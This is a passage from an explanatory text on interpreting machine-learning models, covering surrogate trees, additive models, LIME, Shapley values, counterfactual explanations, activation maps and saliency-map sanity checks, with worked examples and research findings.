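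They tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and on speech recordings. Among models that needed equally short trees, theirs predicted better than networks with standard penalties on the weights, and usually better than trees trained directly on the data. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the prediction task.

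A sepsis specialist read two of the trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing, which he found sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one. These odd predictions led to hypotheses about missing variables, and Wu and colleagues count this as a success for the method. However, in a separate measurement on smaller networks, the tree and the network agreed least on deaths in hospital, at 81%. With so much disagreement, the odd predictions might have come from the tree rather than the network, and checking would have required running such patients through the network.

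A single tree may also be a poor fit because the network treats different groups differently. For such cases, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) describes a version that encourages a small tree within each of several regions that people define in advance.

### Additive models and the asthma patients

Researchers can also leave out the network and train a model that has only the lower terms of the functional ANOVA. Sums of single-variable curves are fairly easy to read but often less accurate than models with interactions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore proposed adding a small number of pairs:

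score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Training first finds the best sum of single-variable curves, then searches the remaining error for the most useful pairs of variables. A person can view each variable's curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured map. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) lists several later versions that use neural networks to learn the terms.

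The best-known example is Lipton's case of pneumonia patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived.) But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care.

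The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network could have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could change the weight for asthma by hand.

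Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The model had 56 terms, one for each fact and ten for pairs of facts, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by roughly 0.02 on that dataset, so the additive model achieved most of the same improvement. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time its effect was shown in one graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause.

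The project's readable rules revealed a probable fault in the neural networks without approximating them. They could do so because both kinds of model had learned from the same records, and the fault lay in the records. Projecting the networks onto single-variable effects would probably have revealed it too. But if a network had predicted a lower risk only for asthma patients over 65 with a high temperature, the projection would have left much of that effect in the residual.

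Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the original model is a good one for health insurers and needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the usual care, and under that care asthma is associated with a lower risk.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects to using surrogates for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who don't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Frosst and Hinton in effect treat the original as unnecessary when they discard the network and keep only the surrogate, which is less accurate.

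Rudin also points out that a surrogate can agree with a model and still misdescribe it, because it may reach the same outputs from different inputs. Her example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a statistical model that related COMPAS scores to race while controlling for criminal history, later offences, age and gender. It found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to be predicted to commit a future crime, and 77% more likely to be predicted to commit a violent one.

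According to Rudin, this was a linear model of a score that seems not to be linear, particularly in age. COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a score depends only on age and gives 8 points at age 20 and 2 points at both 40 and 60. In the available records, everyone in group A is 20 or 60, and everyone in group B is 40. The formula

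11 − 0.15 × age − 3 (for members of group B)

then reproduces every score exactly. Its fidelity is 100%, and it contains a large penalty for belonging to group A, although the score ignores group membership. A 40-year-old from group A would expose the mistake, because the formula gives 5 points and the real score gives 2. Outsiders can't run this test on COMPAS, since the company that sells it keeps the model secret.

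Rudin's criticism applies to what people can infer from the fitted model about how COMPAS works. It doesn't affect ProPublica's finding that COMPAS mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. A score can produce unequal errors without using race, and people may object to those errors however they arise. The company behind COMPAS disputed ProPublica's analysis as a whole.

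### When an approximation can still inform

Rudin mainly proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. But she accepts that many so-called explanations are useful summaries of a model's predictions, and suggests calling them summaries or trends. A defender of inspection can build on this, because an approximation with a known error can tell people a good deal if they know where it may fail and use it only for questions it can help answer.

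The largest possible residual is more useful to know than the average. In the worked example, the residual of 3x₁ + 2x₂ is 1.5x₂x₃, which is never larger than 1.5 in size. When the projection gives 5 or −5, the residual can't change the decision. When it gives 1 or −1, the residual can, and somebody needs to look at x₃. Four of the eight cases are therefore safe and four are doubtful, and both errors are among the doubtful ones. The same method works for the projection 3x₁ + 0.65x₂, whose residual never exceeds 2.85 in size. Results of 3.65 or −3.65 are safe and results of 2.35 or −2.35 are doubtful, however often x₃ is +1. A limit on the largest residual therefore still holds after a distribution shift that makes the average misleading.

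For real networks, people usually know only the average disagreement between the network and the simpler model on a set of test cases. Checking every case is rarely possible, since 40 yes-or-no inputs already allow about a trillion combinations. One alternative is to build the residual into the model from the start. Wu and colleagues combined a hidden Markov model, which sorts each hour of a patient's stay into one of several states that people can examine, with a neural network that corrects its predictions. For predicting mechanical ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 when a tree imitating the network part needed 28 questions on average. For a network alone to do as well, the tree imitating it needed 60. In the combined model, people know exactly which part of a prediction comes from the network, although 28 questions are still a lot to follow.

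An investigator who has both the network and the surrogate can also run them on the case in question. This partly answers the reader who asked Barnett what to do about the 10–15% of cases in which the tree and the network disagree, since the investigator would at least know that the tree doesn't apply. But agreement on one case is not enough to trust the surrogate's reasons. Suppose all three inputs are +1 and the surrogate is 3x₁ + 0.65x₂. The function gives 6.5 and the surrogate 3.65, so both recommend parole. The surrogate implies that changing x₁ would reverse the decision and changing x₂ would not, but the opposite is true of the function. The investigator can discover this by changing each input in turn and rerunning the network. If they use the surrogate to choose which inputs to change, they will never try x₃, because the surrogate doesn't include it.

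## Explaining one decision with a local approximation

To find out why a model refused one prisoner parole, an investigator can use a simple function that matches the model only for that prisoner and others like him. This is often much easier than matching the model for everybody. McCluskey's sum was a function of this kind.

"Local" here means close to the case in question, not limited to a part of the network. How close depends on what a person wants to know. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compare the problem to telling a driver how to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but roads double back, so a longer trip needs different directions. They also fit straight lines to a curve around a single point, and the line slopes up or down depending on how much of the curve it has to cover.

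### LIME

The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works for any model that the investigator can run. One of their examples is a model that sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain why the model put a particular post under atheism, LIME takes four steps:

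1. It makes thousands of variants of the post by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the model on each variant and records the output.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the more the variant resembles the original post.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one term per word and no more than K words.

For one post, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but partly because of words in their headers.

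In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the variants z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which for text is infinite if g uses more than K words. The result is a projection in which nearby cases count most. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard shortcut called Lasso and then fits their coefficients.

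The width can change the explanation completely. Take the function from the previous section, f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5x₂x₃, and a prisoner with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1. The output is −0.5, so the model refuses parole. Suppose LIME tries all eight combinations of inputs and reduces a combination's weight by the same factor for every input that differs from the prisoner's. Without a limit on the number of terms, it gets these results:

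| Factor per differing input | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ | Simple model's output for this prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases count equally) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.75 | −0.125 |
| Almost 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The widest neighbourhood gives the same projection as in the previous section, and that projection leaves out x₃ and wrongly recommends parole. With the narrowest neighbourhood, the simple model gives the right output for this prisoner and for anyone who differs from him in only one input. But if the investigator asks for an explanation with only two inputs, LIME leaves out x₃ at all three widths, although changing x₃ alone would reverse the decision.

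The shape of the weighting matters as well as its width. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's exponential weights with a different set significantly changed how much credit each input got for non-linear effects. The investigator must also choose what to vary. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain a model that calls a photo "retro" because it is sepia-toned. They also warn that if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, but LIME can measure how well the simple model fits the variants and report this to the user.

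To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews. Each model used at most ten words from any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's ten-word explanations found over 90% of those words. But a method that does well on these models may do worse on a deep network.

### Shapley values

LIME's terms need not add up to the model's output. People who want to divide a decision into shares that do can use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With M inputs in all, the share of input i is

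φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average change in the expected output when someone learns input i, over every order in which they could learn the inputs.

For the prisoner above, with each input equally likely to be +1 or −1 across all prisoners, the calculation needs eight averages:

| Known inputs | Average output | Sum of their Shapley values |
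|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | −2 | −2.75 |
| x₃ | 0 | −0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 3 | 2.25 |
| x₂ and x₃ | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| All three | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Learning x₃ leaves the average unchanged if x₂ is still unknown, and lowers it by 1.5 if x₂ is known. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so x₃ gets −0.75. In the same way, x₂ gets the average of −2 and −3.5, which is −2.75, and x₁ gets 3. The shares sum to −0.5, the difference between the output for this prisoner and the overall average of 0.

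Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their use of Shapley values SHAP. They showed that no other way of dividing a prediction into a sum has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

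They also found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it uses particular weights. This version, Kernel SHAP, fits a sum of shares to the averages in the middle column of the table and weights a set of s known inputs by

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to be exact there. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a fit of this kind is only certain to add up to the output if both of these weights are infinite, and LIME's are not. With three inputs, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3, so Kernel SHAP minimises the ordinary squared error. The Shapley values match two of the six averages and miss the other four by 0.75 each, and no other three numbers that sum to −0.5 do better. With many inputs there are too many sets to try, so Kernel SHAP runs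 the model on a sample of them.

The shares are correct by this definition, but they don't show that x₃ acts only through x₂. A reader who sees −0.75 would probably think that x₃ = 1 counts slightly against a prisoner, yet for a prisoner with x₂ = 1, the same x₃ = 1 gets a share of +0.75. *KernelSHAP-IQ*, a 2024 extension of the least-squares method, also estimates values for combinations of inputs. Here it would give the pair x₂ and x₃ an interaction of −1.5, but the explanation would be longer.

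The shares also depend on the comparison group. If x₃ is −1 for 95% of prisoners, as in the previous section's second example, the average output is still 0, but the shares for the same model and prisoner become 3, −2.075 and −1.425. When inputs are correlated, one must also choose whether to fill in the unknown inputs at random, which may create impossible people, or only with values that occur together with the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the two approaches give the same shares only if the inputs are independent.

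### Counterfactual explanations

Changing x₃ from 1 to −1 raises the output from −0.5 to 2.5, and the prisoner gets parole. The input with the smallest Shapley value can therefore reverse the decision by itself. Changing x₂ alone can also reverse it, but changing x₁, which has the largest Shapley value, lowers the output further.

Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people this kind of information directly. A counterfactual explanation states which inputs would have had to be different for the model to give another result. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an input x′ that is close to the original x but gives the desired output y′, by minimising

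λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

It raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This distance favours solutions that change only a few inputs, so the explanations are short.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what each student would need for an average prediction. For the same network, the answer changed with the definition of "close". With ordinary squared distance, one white student needed to raise his grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the distance described above, he could keep his grade average but needed to raise his exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

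For two Black students, the explanation was that they would have got an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is good evidence that the network used race. Race didn't appear in the explanations for the three white students, although the same network made their predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, and think statistics on many decisions uncover bias better than explanations of single decisions.

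A counterfactual describes how the model would respond to different inputs, but it doesn't guarantee the result if the customer acts on it. If she earns more by changing careers, other facts in her file may change too, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

### Disagreement and instability

Data scientists often use more than one of these methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had seen explanations disagree. Most didn't mind if the numbers differed, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

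Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. One test used a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven facts about each defendant. Of the 15 pairs of methods, ten ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. However, when LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the same patches of an image, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

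In a separate survey, 14 people said they ran into such disagreements at work. Half followed personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to use or had the best theory behind it. Five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

Sarpong and Commey argue in defence that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both use the same baseline and the same way of removing or changing inputs. Otherwise, they say, it reflects those choices. The running example supports them, because the narrowest version of LIME gives x₃ a coefficient of −1.5 and SHAP gives it −0.75, and both values are correct. They propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with an attribution (a division of a prediction among its inputs). This would help experts, but a defendant who receives two conflicting bar charts would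 still need someone to tell him which one is relevant to his question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, treats agreement between explanation methods as a training goal. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still leave out the same interaction.

A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. LIME creates its variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies it as a source of uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing a continuous input, such as age, with a few bands. This changed LIME's ranking of inputs less than running LIME again did. With SHAP, up to 94% of cases had a large change in their values while the predicted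 class stayed the same, although the changes were mostly in the size of the values and not in which input ranked first.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data for detecting unfair models. When there are few inputs, SHAP can run every combination of them instead of a random sample, as Krishna and colleagues did with all 128 combinations of the seven COMPAS facts. But stability doesn't guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusion, and Krishna and colleagues note that people can deliberately make such explanations misleading.

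### What attributions cannot reveal

Many people take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a value of zero to mean that the input has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither follows. It cites a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival.

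A SHAP value doesn't necessarily show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a credit model's only input is income. The SHAP value for a person's income must then be her score minus the average score. If her score is 5 and the average is 3, the value is 2. It would be 2 whether a slightly higher income raised her score or lowered it, because the calculation uses only her score and the average.

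The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any method that is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that it treats each input separately when the inputs don't interact. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by adjusting what the model does further away. If a rule based only on SHAP values is at least 80% likely to detect a certain behaviour in every model that has it, the rule must also be at least 80% likely to report that behaviour in some model that doesn't have it, so in the worst case the rule is no better than guessing.

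The proof assumes that the model can be fairly complex and that inputs take a continuous range of values, though it could be extended to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients. Trained networks might be easier to read than specially constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five datasets of ordinary records and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the ordinary records, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

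Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. In one of their examples, ten pixels might contain a watermark that the model shouldn't use. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of a given size over 90% of the time, without false alarms. That many runs is practical for a computer, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to vary together.

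In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an incomplete explanation of a model can often be enough to judge whether a decision was justified. The explanation must resemble the beliefs and aims people cite for their own decisions, and it must track the model's behaviour. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a full account of the network's calculations. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP values can fail to track the model's behaviour even for inputs close to the one being explained, so Zerilli's argument supports an explanation only once that explanation has been shown to track the model.

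Explanations of single decisions can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell huskies from wolves using photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions, and three still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The researchers had deliberately given the model a flaw that is easy to see in a picture, and most flaws are harder to spot.

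### Choosing a method for the question

Shapley values can show what contributed to a refusal, as long as the explanation includes the comparison group. "Compared with the average prisoner, x₂ lowered your score by 2.75" is meaningful, but the prisoner can't tell from it what to change.

If the prisoner wants to know what would have changed the decision, a counterfactual is better, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once. Several counterfactuals are better still, since a program that stopped at x₂ would have left out x₃.

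It is harder to tell from an explanation of the first case whether the model would treat a similar case the same way. Another prisoner, who differs from the first only in x₃, gets parole with a score of 2.5. His Shapley value for x₂ is −1.25 instead of −2.75, although both men have the same x₂. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood predicts his score correctly. For a third man, who differs from the first in both x₂ and x₃, it predicts 9.5, but the model gives 3.5. A local explanation can suggest which similar cases to try, but the investigator has to run the model on them to see how it treats them.

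## Pictures of what a network represents

LIME, Shapley values and most surrogates need only a network's inputs and outputs. People can also look at the activations between input and output, but one layer may produce thousands for every input, so researchers turn them into pictures. Four kinds of picture are common, and each leaves out some information.

| Picture | What goes in | What it draws | What it leaves out |
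|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | One layer's activations for many inputs | One point per input, placed along the two directions in which activations vary most | Variation in all other directions |
| t-SNE or UMAP map | The same | One point per input, placed near its closest neighbours | Most longer distances, and any meaning for the axes |
| Saliency map | One input and one output score | A brightness for each pixel | What the network does with the pixels |
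| Optimised image | One unit, usually without any real images | An image that strongly excites the unit | How the unit responds to everything else |

### Maps of activations

To make a map, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records one layer's activations each time. If the layer has 100 units, every input becomes a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. With v₁ and v₂ as the first two directions, an input with activations a goes on the page at

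(v₁ · a, v₂ · a)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The other 98 directions disappear. Researchers also use singular vectors, which work in nearly the same way but without first subtracting the average activation.

t-SNE and UMAP don't keep any fixed directions. t-SNE arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, gives each link a strength, and looks for a flat layout that reproduces these links as well as possible. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* credits UMAP with arguably keeping more of the overall arrangement than t-SNE, which tends to disregard it.

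Olah's *Visualizing Representations* was an early argument for inspecting networks with such maps. In one example, a network recognised handwritten digits using a single middle layer of 100 units. The ten digits were mixed together in a plot of the raw images but much better separated in a plot of the middle layer. In another example, a network translated English into French by first converting the English sentence into one list of numbers. A t-SNE map grouped these lists mainly by the sentence's first word, which surprised Olah. This may have been because the network was just about to produce the first French word, or because the first word is harder to translate, since the network chooses each later word knowing the one before it.

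The map showed something people might not have thought to look for. But the network then translated the rest of the sentence, so its list must have contained the other words too, even though they barely affected the map. Olah also found static plots of little use, because a point's position doesn't explain what the point is. He wanted people to be able to look up individual points as well as see the whole plot.

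### How many dimensions distances need

Three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, but four can't. The closest four can come is a square, whose diagonals are about 1.4 times as long as its sides.

The distortion grows with more points. Suppose a network represents 10,000 inputs as all equally different, which requires 9,999 dimensions. If we place them on a flat sheet with the closest pair 1 cm apart and draw a circle 1 cm wide around each point, the circles can't overlap, so together they cover 10,000 times the area of one circle. If the furthest pair is D cm apart, the covered region is at most D + 1 cm across, and no shape of that width has a larger area than a circle. Therefore (D + 1)² is at least 10,000, so the furthest pair is at least 99 times as far apart as the closest pair, even though the network represents both pairs as equally different.

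The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. For n points, there is a map that changes every squared distance by at most a fraction ε if the number of dimensions is at least

8 ln(n) / ε²

For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, this is 8 × 9.21 / 0.04, or about 1,842 dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, use this figure to criticise flat maps of gene activity in cells. They call it a minimum, which is too strong, since points that already lie on a flat sheet need only two dimensions. But Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that some sets of points do need a number of dimensions proportional to ln(n)/ε². Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, completed the proof of a more exact result, that the number needed in the worst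 case for n points that start in d dimensions is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε². The lower limit applies to nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP as well as to linear projections.

These results concern distances, but a map that doesn't preserve distances may still keep neighbours together. Chari and Pachter checked this by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping. On average, the two lists shared fewer than about 14 cells. In another test, they passed evenly scattered random points through a UMAP map fitted to real cells, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these measures of quality were inadequate. They accept that the maps don't preserve distances, but using other measures of neighbourhoods and classes,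 they find that the maps still provide useful biological information.

Two clusters on such a map are a reason to check whether the layer separates two groups of inputs. But the width of the gap between the clusters is poor evidence of how differently the network treats those groups.

### Running a network on fewer dimensions

Researchers can test whether the missing dimensions matter by running the network without them. Friedman and colleagues did this with their bracket-matching networks, which were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each network had two layers and a width of 32, and learned from 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

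A transformer collects information from earlier in the text through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the layer computes a query (q) and a key (k), both lists of numbers. The weight that position i gives to position j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

where the sum runs over every position m up to i. Positions whose keys match the query get most of the weight. In the bracket networks, the first layer appears to work out how many brackets are open at each point, and the second uses this depth to find the bracket that needs closing. After "([]", for example, one bracket is still open, so the depth is 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the second layer's keys and queries on their leading singular vectors, the points were arranged by depth, as this account predicts.

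They then tested whether the picture contained the information the network needed. They calculated singular vectors from 1,000 training strings, replaced each key and query in the second layer with its projection onto the first few vectors, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They scored the network only on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets.

Four dimensions were enough to match the original on familiar bracket patterns but not on new ones. The match was also worse on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones led to the same kind of gap.

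The simplified network often attended to a bracket an even number of levels away from the right one. The first few dimensions preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. On familiar patterns, this information was enough to find the right bracket.

Another simplification kept the keys and queries intact and gave all the attention to the position with the highest weight. This "one-hot" version slightly outperformed the original on strings with deeper nesting and matched it in every other test. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but spread too much of the rest over other positions. Anyone who looked only at where the attention was strongest would have expected the original to do better on these strings than it did.

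Friedman and colleagues repeated the first test with larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. These transformers had four layers with four attention heads per layer, and each head had its own queries and keys. The researchers simplified one head at a time. The simplified networks made the same predictions as the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, programming languages that were not in the training data. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the next bracket.

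The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. For repeated names, keeping only 16 of one head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on unseen languages, counting only characters that the original got right. That head seems to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence and repeating what came next.

These were small networks, and the tests simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole chain of parts might cause larger errors. Using more varied text to choose the dimensions might reduce the errors, but Friedman and colleagues suspect that some features would still be lost because they affect the activations only weakly. They point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers long studied the retina with simple bars and grids, and only more natural images revealed cells that respond when an object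 moves differently from its background.

### Why a little variance can matter a lot

PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most, but the next layer may rely on a direction in which they vary little. Suppose one unit gives 10 or −10 depending on whether a prisoner has earlier arrests, and another gives 1 or −1 depending on whether he is over 30. If all four combinations are equally common, the first unit accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. Now suppose the next layer computes

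(first unit) + 20 × (second unit)

and the network recommends parole if the result is positive. Age alone then determines every decision. A picture of the first principal component keeps 99% of the variance and leaves out the only unit that matters.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a one, and the hard question was whether an odd number of four other digits were ones. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, including for lists they hadn't seen. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the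 variance and the hard one for only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and the answer to the hard question had no visible effect.

Lampinen and colleagues then had the network answer using only the leading components. With two components, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, the network lost the ability to answer the easy question before the hard one. Teaching the network more easy questions pushed the hard one into still later components. t-SNE did somewhat better when there was one easy question, but with enough easy questions, the hard one became difficult to find there too.

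They also checked that the network used these weak signals. Shifting the activations along the direction that represented the hard answer reversed that answer for every input, and changed the easy answers only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one. A feature that accounted for 5% of the variance was therefore just as necessary for its own output as one that accounted for 50%.

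Easy features take up more of the variance in a network's representations partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance. But no simple rule would let an inspector correct for all these effects. In one experiment with images of single objects, a common type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn.

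The share of variance that a picture keeps measures how well it reproduces the activations, but the network's calculation may depend on the variance left out. This may also explain the bracket results, if unfamiliar patterns need finer features that the leading dimensions omit. The 2025 paper gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted, so the patterns in its memory can look unrelated to the calculation.

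### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of one image affected one output score. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the pixel's value. Some methods multiply the gradient by that value. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the layers and drops negative gradients. GradCAM takes the grids of activations from the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, and adds them up, which highlights broad patches of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation to get finer detail.

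People often judge saliency maps by whether they highlight the object in the photo. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed why this is a poor test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. If a method explains what the network has learned, its maps should change greatly. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a map of a medical scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

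Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the originals, and a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which a map showing only the size of the values would hide.

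Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance for a network with a single scanning layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In an even patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the sky meets a wing, so outlines appear in the map whatever the network has learned.

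*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the tests need to rule out other influences on the maps, such as the task. In a photo of a bird against an empty sky, for example, any map has little to highlight besides the bird. On specially designed tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation in particular, but a map's looking sensible is still weak evidence that it reflects the network.

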